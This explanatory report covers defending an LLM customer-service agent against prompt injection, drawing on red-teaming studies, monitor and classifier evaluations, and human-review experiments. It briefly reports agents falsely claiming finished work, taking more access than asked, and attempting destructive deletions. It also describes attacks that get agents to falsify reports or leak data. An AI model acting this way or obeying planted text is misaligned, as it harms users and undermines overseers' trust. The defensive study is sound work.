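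FIDES does not require a fixed plan, which makes it easier to add to an existing agent. However, one untrusted document normally marks the rest of the session as untrusted. Every customer conversation at the help desk starts with an untrusted message, so if the refund tool blocks refunds in untrusted sessions, no customer can get an automatic refund. If a person can override each block, the company is again approving refunds by hand. FIDES suits the employees' assistant better because many of its sessions contain no customer text.

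FIDES also has a risky default. It treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label the ticket reader switches off the protection for tickets. Microsoft calls the feature experimental and is asking users whether the default should change. Microsoft has also described prototypes that apply the same approach to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant.

### Four monitors tested with real models

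In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues published a small preprint that compares rules of increasing strictness. The weakest, an allow-list, checks only which tool the model calls. Two others also check the details of the call, such as the recipient, but only one of them guards against disguised values. The strictest, a task-bound monitor, permits only the actions that the user's request requires and restricts where confidential data can go.

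The tests covered 13 tasks and two open models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence.

| Defence | 1.5B model: proposed the attack | 1.5B model: attack carried out | 7B model: proposed the attack | 7B model: attack carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
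| Marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Protected checks on details | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |

The models proposed the attacker's action about as often with a monitor as without one, but the task-bound monitor stopped nearly all of those actions. The larger model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without this monitor. The smaller model completed 71% with it and 50% without it, because the monitor also blocked the model's own mistakes.

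The detector beat every monitor on the larger model. The attacks were fixed in advance, so this does not show how it would fare against someone trying to fool it. On the smaller model, it let 10% of attacks through and reduced completed work to 37%.

These results come from two small models and 13 tasks the researchers wrote themselves. The task-bound monitor also had an advantage, because its permissions matched the list the researchers used to judge whether an action was authorised. A real company has to write that list and will leave things out. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a complete set of rules fails to stop than of how often real rules will work.

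A separate test without a language model shows how much careful programming matters. The researchers collected 33 disguised versions of forbidden requests. Some used an address that ended like an approved one, and others listed a second recipient after a permitted one. The allow-list would have admitted 27 of the 33, the naive checks 18, the protected checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. In the runs with real models, the naive and protected checks performed about equally because the models did not disguise their requests.

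The paper's remaining results are simulations. In one, a completely compromised model obeys every attack and tries every disguise. Attacks succeeded in 23% of runs under the task-bound monitor, but none caused severe harm on the researchers' scale. Average harm more than doubled when only 80% of the monitor's rules were in place. Prompts and detectors also failed every time against a persistent attacker in the simulation, but the researchers had assumed that these defences weaken with each attempt. Their runs with the larger model did not support that assumption for the detector.

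### Permitted actions with false content

The attacks that got past the task-bound monitor on real models all came from one task. The user asked for a report on the pressure in an industrial system, and the planted text told the model to falsify the report. The monitor allowed the model to write the report to that file in that format, and it had no rule for checking whether the pressure was actually normal.

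The smaller model falsified the report in 2 of 156 attacks, and the larger one did so in 12 of 156. If the researchers spread the attacks evenly over the 13 tasks, each task received 12, so the larger model falsified the report every time it was attacked on that task. Its overall attack success rate of 8% would then come entirely from this task, with the monitor stopping every attack on the other 12.

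More checks on recipients and file names would not help, and the designs described earlier have the same weakness. CaMeL can send the intended customer the wrong manual. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule.

The researchers' harm scale understates this problem because it scores harm by tool. Writing a file scores only 3 out of 10, whatever the file contains. A false pressure reading could lead an operator to keep running a system that is about to fail. At the help desk, telling a customer that a swollen battery is safe to charge could do more damage than any single refund.

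The company can shrink the gap by giving the model less to write. Software can insert the official battery warning word for word, calculate the refund and copy the delivery date from the order. The model then writes only the text whose truth depends on the situation, such as a diagnosis of a fault or a summary of complaints. Rules cannot check that text, so it is the strongest candidate for human approval.

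### Links, code and database queries

A model's answer can also do harm if other software treats it as more than text. Willison lists 17 cases between 2023 and 2025 in which researchers extracted data from products such as ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The suppliers fixed most of them by blocking the path the data took out of the product rather than by making the model refuse.

Attackers often use links and images to steal data because a web address can carry stolen text. The safest rule is that the model never writes an address. Instead, it gives a document's number, and software looks up the link. Meta suggests a looser rule for a travel assistant, which may open addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it has written itself.

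Even a fixed list of links can leak a little information if the attacker can see which page someone requests. Choosing one of 1,024 links conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a ten-digit phone number needs about 33, so four such choices are enough to leak one. Links to the company's own site avoid this, provided outsiders cannot read its traffic records.

If the staff dashboard inserts the model's answer directly into a web page, the employee's browser may run any script the answer contains, using the employee's login. Web software can prevent this by converting special characters so that the browser displays them as text. Code that the model writes to be run, such as a calculation, should run in a sandbox with a time limit and no access to passwords or the network.

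Parameterised queries protect a database only if the programmer writes the structure. If the model composes the whole query, an attacker who controls the model controls the structure too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest prepared queries with gaps for the model to fill:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

At the help desk, the model should supply only the order number, and software should take the customer's identity from the login. A deceived model can then request any order, but the software will return only those belonging to the logged-in customer. Analysts who need free-form queries can use a read-only account on a copy of the data without names and addresses.

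### Limits on spending and actions

An attacker can do damage without stealing anything, simply by making the assistant work. Language-model suppliers usually charge by the token, and an agent reads its growing record again at each step. If the first prompt has L tokens and each step adds a more, the input for n steps is

total input = nL + a × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a supplier charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The first prompt has 3,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000, and the model writes 300 tokens per step.

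| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one request | Cost of 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35,000 | 1,500 | $0.13 | $638 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 3,000 | $0.41 | $2,025 |
| 50 | 2,600,000 | 15,000 | $8.03 | $40,125 |

Ten times as many steps cost about 63 times as much, though discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference. If each of the help desk's 2,000 daily actions takes five steps, a normal day costs about $255. A limit on requests does little to prevent a much larger bill. An attacker with 100 accounts and a limit of 50 requests each can send 5,000 requests, and if each one runs for 50 steps, the bill for the day is about $40,000.

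A limit of ten steps reduces the bill to about $2,000, and a daily allowance of $1 per account reduces it to $100. The allowance still covers seven ordinary requests. The company also needs a limit on message length, because a customer could paste a whole book into the first message.

The company needs a cap on total spending, but a few accounts can use up the total and shut every customer out if it is the only limit. With a total of $500 a day, about 62 of the long requests are enough, and two accounts can send them. Each account should therefore have its own allowance, much smaller than the total. Planted text can also send the assistant into a loop during an innocent customer's session, so a customer who runs out of allowance should be passed to a human agent rather than locked out.

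The same kind of limit restricts a deceived model's actions. If genuine refunds average $500 an hour, the company could stop automatic refunds at $1,000 an hour until someone reviews them. An attack that passes every other check then costs at most $1,000 before a person sees it. Email also needs a limit, which should be low for messages to many customers at once because a mass mailing cannot be undone.

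### Copying a model through its interface

Someone who can question a model can use its answers to train another. They send many varied questions, save the answers and train a new model to give similar ones. The new model can reproduce much of the original's behaviour on the subjects the questions covered, although this does not recover the original weights. Copying a model this way avoids part of the cost of developing one.

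Request limits slow down model copying, although a copier can spread the questions over many accounts, as can someone copying a document store. Withholding token probabilities also helps, because a copier can learn more from them than from the finished answer. Neither measure can stop copying altogether, because any answer that is useful to a customer can also be used to train a copy.

The help desk has little to lose if its model is copied, provided it rents that model, because the general abilities belong to the supplier and the answers come mostly from public manuals. It could still end up paying for the queries if an outsider uses the customer chat to copy the supplier's model for free. The action selector makes the chat nearly useless for this, because it returns only fixed actions. Copying is a more serious threat to a company that sells access to a model it has fine-tuned on expert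 work. That company may have to rely on contracts and on checking who its customers are.

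## Testing whether the defences hold

A company that has installed detectors, narrow tools and spending limits still has to find out whether they work. The easiest test is to run a public collection of known attacks against the system and count how many succeed. This will catch a faulty installation, but a low count is weak evidence of safety, because the attacks were written for older models by people who had never seen the company's defences. The developers of those defences have also often seen the attacks and trained on them.

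A list can also leave out the technique that would have worked. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, put this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a system withstands a determined attacker who uses only technique c. A system is only as strong as its weakest point, so

lowest R(c) among the techniques tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all techniques

Leaving a technique out of a test can therefore overstate the system's safety but never understate it. In one cited test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could try anything, but in only 36% when the attacker had to imitate the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently spent too few attempts on it.

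### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities, knowing how the defence works and repeatedly revising the attack after seeing what the system does. A strong test allows the attacker to do both.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In each new attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, scored the system's response and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. Some attacks used the model's gradients to choose tokens. Others trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successes. Others had a language model rewrite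 earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people.

The table shows seven of the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL was tested. The search is the version that rewrites earlier attempts.

| Defence | Type | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
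|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marked text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | User's request repeated after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request, to compare tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% |
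| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. The success rate of attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%, and attacks on StruQ, which also relies on training, succeeded every time. Two defences against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed 98% and 100% of the time. With Data Sentinel in place, the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

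Knowing the defence helped the attacker. The search succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so testing with it could not have shown whether any defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the model alone, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Some defences are therefore worth having, though Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates too.

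People did better than the search. The contestants together broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. The best individual broke 75%. Most submissions still failed, and only 0.4% worked against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a 0.4% success rate for a scenario that somebody had broken.

### Attackers who rehearse

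These attackers had unusual advantages. Their search received the detectors' confidence scores after each attempt, whereas someone who posts in the help desk's forum may never see an answer. The results show what a well-equipped attacker can achieve but do not predict how often real attacks will succeed.

But an attacker can practise elsewhere. Many detectors are free to download, and anyone can rent the same language model as the company. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a small version of Meta-SecAlign, using 100 examples from one question-answering task. They tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of them new to the attacking model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time on average, while the trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and almost always within ten. On the three benchmarks that used retrieved documents, it succeeded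 88% to 97% of the time with one attempt. An attacker who has practised this well may need to plant only one ticket.

The attacker's training also affects the result. On AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues hijacked GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts and 38% of the time within ten attempts. After they trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, the rates rose to 52% and 75%, although GPT-5-nano and its defences had not changed. A published success rate depends on both the attacker and the defence, so it is hard to interpret without a description of each.

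### Detectors outside their training data

Companies often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether a good score on one benchmark predicts a good score on another. The study ran 15 detectors on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and on the tool outputs of two agent benchmarks. One of the agent benchmarks, τ-bench, imitates customer service at a retailer and an airline, much like the help desk. Liu planted attacks in its product names, which an outside seller might write. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught when set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

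| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. None contained the attack strings used in the test, but they had the same form. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool outputs containing those attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording apparently did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text that resembled tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between that text and the tests.

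These detection rates are optimistic, because the attacks did not adapt to the detectors and Liu set the thresholds using the same harmless texts used in the test. False alarms are easier to predict, since detectors that raised many on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other. At its default setting, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change, and it would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The help desk can measure its own false alarm rate without attacks by running a week of ordinary tickets and tool outputs through each detector.

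### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers use successful attacks to train agents as well as to test them. A program attacks the agent, and the developers save all the attacks that work and train the agent to resist them. It seems that a larger collection of attacks should make the agent safer.

He and colleagues compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on two small models and 560 practice tasks. They trained each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct actions. They then tested the models against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks in each case.

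| Model and training method | RL-Hammer: attacks collected | RL-Hammer: tasks hijacked | PISmith: attacks collected | PISmith: tasks hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 (27.5%) | 7,132 | 19 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 6 (15%) | 7,132 | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 (25%) | 1,783 | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 6 (15%) | 1,783 | 8 (20%) |

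The larger collection produced an agent that was easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The finding rests mainly on the first row, and if the two results came from separate samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

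The experiment also compares two trained agents, so it does not show that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training. A study that Damianakis and Psounis cite comes closer to showing harm. Its researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of them variations on two templates, to an agent's training, and an unfamiliar kind of attack then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

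He and colleagues attribute the problem at least partly to repetition. An attacking program earns the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one, so once it discovers that it can claim the user's task is already finished, it keeps using that claim. Both programs had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick and remain vulnerable to the rest. This explains why extra copies would not help, but it is less clear why they would hurt. They may crowd rarer attacks out of the training.

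To measure repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a short dictionary of strategies. They then scored how well the dictionary explained unfamiliar attacks, from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20 however many attacks it collected. Their own program, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It gives the attacking model a bonus for each attack:

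bonus = success × (1 − how fully known strategies explain the attack)

An attack scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, however original it is. PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. The agents trained on those attacks did best, with 20% of tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after imitation, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

The complete PIPETTE method, which also changes how the agent is trained, kept hijackings to 10% or less on three models when attackers could revise each attack about 250 times. But those attackers were not told how PIPETTE works, so the test covered only one of the two abilities that make an attack adaptive.

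A company whose supplier claims to have tested against thousands of successful attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used. Damianakis and Psounis count techniques using a catalogue of 34, and report the share that worked at least once. Their program found a working attack against Qwen3.6-35B for over 90% of the techniques, while no rival program exceeded 65%.

### A test plan for the help desk

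The company should write down its choices before the first test, because it is tempting to redefine success after seeing the results.

| Item | Choice for the help desk |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | An unjustified refund, customers' details sent to an outsider, or false safety advice, each scored separately |
| Access | A customer who can post in the forum and question the assistant, knows which model and detector it uses, and has practised on a copy |
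| Number of attempts | Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on each scenario |
| Success criterion | Money or data reaches a test account, or a person confirms that the advice is false |
| Harmless tasks | 300 ordinary tickets, including some with unusual formatting or many requests |
| Held-out attacks | A set from outside testers that the people who build the defences never see |
| Retesting | A short set after every change, and the full set after a change of model, detector, tool or instructions |

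Each of the attacker's goals needs its own score because different controls protect against different goals. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search because a plan fixed in advance made most of the attacks fail automatically. Testing such a control means attacking what it does not protect, such as the content of an answer. If no attack succeeds against the refund tool but half make the assistant give false battery advice, an average would hide the false advice, which is the more dangerous failure.

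Automatic scoring can also mislead. In one of Nasr's experiments, the attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, which did not show a real weakness. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand. The help desk can check for emails and refunds in the test mail and payment systems instead of relying on the model's report of what it did.

Testing with harmless tasks shows whether a defence stops attacks by making the assistant useless. In He's experiments, imitation training on the two older collections cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to about 16%. The company should also count how often the assistant finishes a customer's request when an attack is present.

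Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of retesting with held-out attacks. In auto mode, a classifier checks a coding agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had fooled the classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

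That 2% is a good reason to rerun old attacks after every repair. A repair can also create a weakness elsewhere. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. Held-out attacks also need replacing once developers have studied the failures, because the set is no longer unseen.

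A full test with 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios takes 10,000 runs. At the earlier estimate of $0.13 for a five-step request, that costs about $1,300, plus the cost of the attacking model and the testers' time. The company can afford this when it adopts a new model, but probably not every time someone edits a help article.

### What zero successes can show

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The testers ran each scenario ten times and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's comparable review mode succeeded in 5.83% of attempts.

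As with the 43 GitHub attacks, zero successes are compatible with a success rate above zero. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which the chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 720, the bound is 0.42%. With n = 72, it is 4.1%.

The first bound applies to those 72 scenarios. If Trajectory Labs ran them again many times, the average success rate should be below 0.42%. This holds even if some scenarios are easier to attack than others, provided that the runs of each scenario are independent.

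The second bound fits a claim about new scenarios of the same kind, because the test sampled only 72 of them. It means that ten attempts should produce at least one success in fewer than 4.1% of such scenarios. Polling 72 people ten times each does not provide 720 opinions, and repeated runs of one scenario are similar. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

effective n = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

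where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, the effective number is 720, and if ρ is 1, it is 72. At ρ = 0.5 it is 131, which gives a bound of 2.3%. A test with no successes provides no way to estimate ρ, so 4.1% is the safer figure.

If attackers plant 1,000 help-desk tickets a year, about four would succeed at a rate of 0.42% and about 41 at a rate of 4.1%. Each ticket is a new scenario, so the company should plan with the higher figure unless it has better evidence.

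Even that figure applies only if the planted tickets resemble the attacks in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the result shows that those attacks did not carry over to the newer models. Nobody then adapted them to Opus 5 by trial and error. The test also shows little about how much protection auto mode adds, since Anthropic reports that, without auto mode, attacks on its latest models succeed only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

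More scenarios of the same kind would lower both bounds, but the bounds still wouldn't apply to a different kind of attack. When Nasr and colleagues tried the fixed template on GPT-5 Mini, the template failed on all 80 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. The adaptive search then succeeded on 75% of the same tasks.

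## Deciding whether human review adds protection

Testing cannot rule out kinds of attack that nobody tried, so some risk remains however well the defences perform. Many companies respond by having a person approve what the model proposes, and Meta's Rule of Two allows this for agents that need all three dangerous properties in one session. An approval step adds protection only if the person refuses dangerous actions that the software would have let through. In a large experiment published in August 2026, people rarely refused such actions.

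### What a person could catch

Someone who knows batteries can spot false advice about them, but ordinary code cannot. A person may also notice that a request is odd without having seen the trick before, whereas detectors often do badly on attacks that don't resemble their training data.

People can also look for evidence outside the text, as when an inspector asks the finance department about a changed rule. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes fieldwork in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The analysts spent much of their effort collecting evidence from several systems, but the decision depended on their judgement and their knowledge of the organisation. The researchers built an AI assistant that gathered the evidence and drafted the reports, but left the decision to the analysts.

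Another argument is that a model and a model-based detector may fail on the same text. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(model deceived) × P(detector misses, if the model is deceived)

Suppose 4% of attacks succeed against the help desk's model, and the detector misses 10% of attacks. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.4% of attacks get past both. If the detector misses half of the attacks that succeed against the model, 2% get past both, five times as many. Such overlap could easily happen when one supplier trains the model and the detector on similar text.

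The auto mode classifier, for example, itself ran on an Anthropic language model, Sonnet 4.6, when the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described it. To reduce the overlap, Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Text planted in a web page never reaches it, and neither do the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

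A person's failures should overlap less with a model's, because people learn about the world differently. This is plausible but uncertain, and we could check it with the August experiment.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Models also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what an action will affect. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another incident, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

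People who supervise agents often have to deal with such errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 41% often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The most common reason for stepping in, named by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, while 34% named risky or destructive commands.

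At the help desk, the assistant could refund the wrong item on the right customer's order. The code that checks the order, the card and the price would not detect the error. If one action in 200 contains a mistake of this kind, there would be ten a day, or 3,650 a year. The earlier estimate for planted tickets was about 41 successes a year from 1,000 attempts, so on these assumed figures ordinary mistakes would outnumber successful attacks by about 90 to 1. Improved accuracy alone could justify paying a reviewer. But many of these mistakes cost little to correct afterwards, and customers will report most of those that lose them money.

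### Responsibility and Article 14

Someone also has to answer for decisions with serious consequences. A job applicant rejected by a program can ask a recruiter to look again, but this helps only if the recruiter has the authority and information to change the result.

The European Union's AI Act makes this idea a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency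 to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before an organisation acts on a match, two competent people must each verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

*Article 14* applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A program that screens CVs would therefore normally fall under the duty. The help-desk assistant probably would not, because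 answering product questions and paying refunds are not on that list.

The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it does not specify how to test whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Suppose a company's reviewer has a few seconds for each decision and approves everything. The company can blame the reviewer for mistakes, but the review makes no one safer. The company would still pass a checklist that only requires it to have a reviewer, but it would fail an experiment that counts the errors the reviewer catches.

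### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's August experiment measured how often people refused a dangerous command in a permission prompt, the message in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks its user to approve an action. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the prompt's text had changed.

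The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. At the help desk, where the assistant proposes an action every 43 seconds, a person who had to approve them all would reach the fiftieth in 36 minutes. But the drop could also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic does not say how it decided where in each session to put the dangerous command.

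Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users reject 3% of its requests to take a single action, and Anthropic suggests that many users are approving by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else would still approve 99.9% of requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions, so they evidently don't accept everything it proposes. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, and many who reject one may prefer another approach. The 39% measures how often users disagree with a plan, and an experiment with harmful plans would be needed to find out how many of those they catch.

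### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
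| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (937 + 6), raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Human review adds less protection than the testers' overall refusal rate would suggest. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their failures had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would probably have caught about 16 of the 116. In this experiment, then, the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some commands looked harmless. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses might come from one or two of them.

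The result is much worse if a person can overrule the classifier. If every blocked command had gone to the tester for a final decision, only the 137 that both rejected would have stayed blocked, and detection would have fallen to 13.0%. These testers did not know when the classifier had objected, so this estimate overstates the danger if people take more care when they do know. Users do face this decision in practice, because Claude sometimes responds to a block by asking them for permission to go ahead.

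The company also has to weigh this small gain against the labour. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the help desk's 2,000 daily proposals would take nearly 17 hours a day. Suppose that 100 dangerous proposals a year reach a classifier that performs as it did in the experiment. The classifier would block 89, and reviewers who do no better than the testers would catch about 0.6 a year from the remaining 11. Reviewers would therefore spend more than 10,000 hours reading for each dangerous action they stopped.

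### Limits of the tester study

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. It also chose the commands, which the announcement does not list, so there is good reason to want an independent replication. Still, small design choices can't explain a difference as large as that between 14% and 89%, and the difference would remain large even if the true human rate were three times as high.

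The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. This is less of a worry because the version in Anthropic's earlier test blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. At that rate, the classifier would block eight harmless actions a day at the help desk.

A more serious limitation is that the testers were not doing their own work. Their files and passwords were not at risk, which they may have guessed, and their main incentive was presumably to finish. They also lacked a real user's knowledge of what the user had agreed to. When Anthropic studied the classifier's errors on real overeager actions, it found that the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. In one case, it treated the instruction "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.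 A tester on somebody else's project would have to guess whether the user meant that.

Anthropic's earlier figures are consistent with this kind of contribution. The classifier missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%). The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had noticed it later, so a person may have stopped some of the nine that the classifier would have allowed. However, the sample does not support a comparison between people and the classifier, because it leaves out every harmful action that nobody noticed.

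Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These figures rely on a model's grading. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, if people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if the approvals help.

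Finally, the testers performed only one kind of review, approving single commands while busy with something else, with no time set aside for checking and no colleague to ask. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers), and its earlier article says the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". Neither article measures how well careful human review works, so the recommendation is based on judgement.

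### Developers on their own projects

If the testers approved dangerous commands because nothing was at stake, developers would probably be more careful with their own code. Surveys suggest that developers are somewhat more selective but still approve a good deal without looking closely.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so reviewers who approve a request to read a file without checking it closely may be saving their attention for riskier requests.

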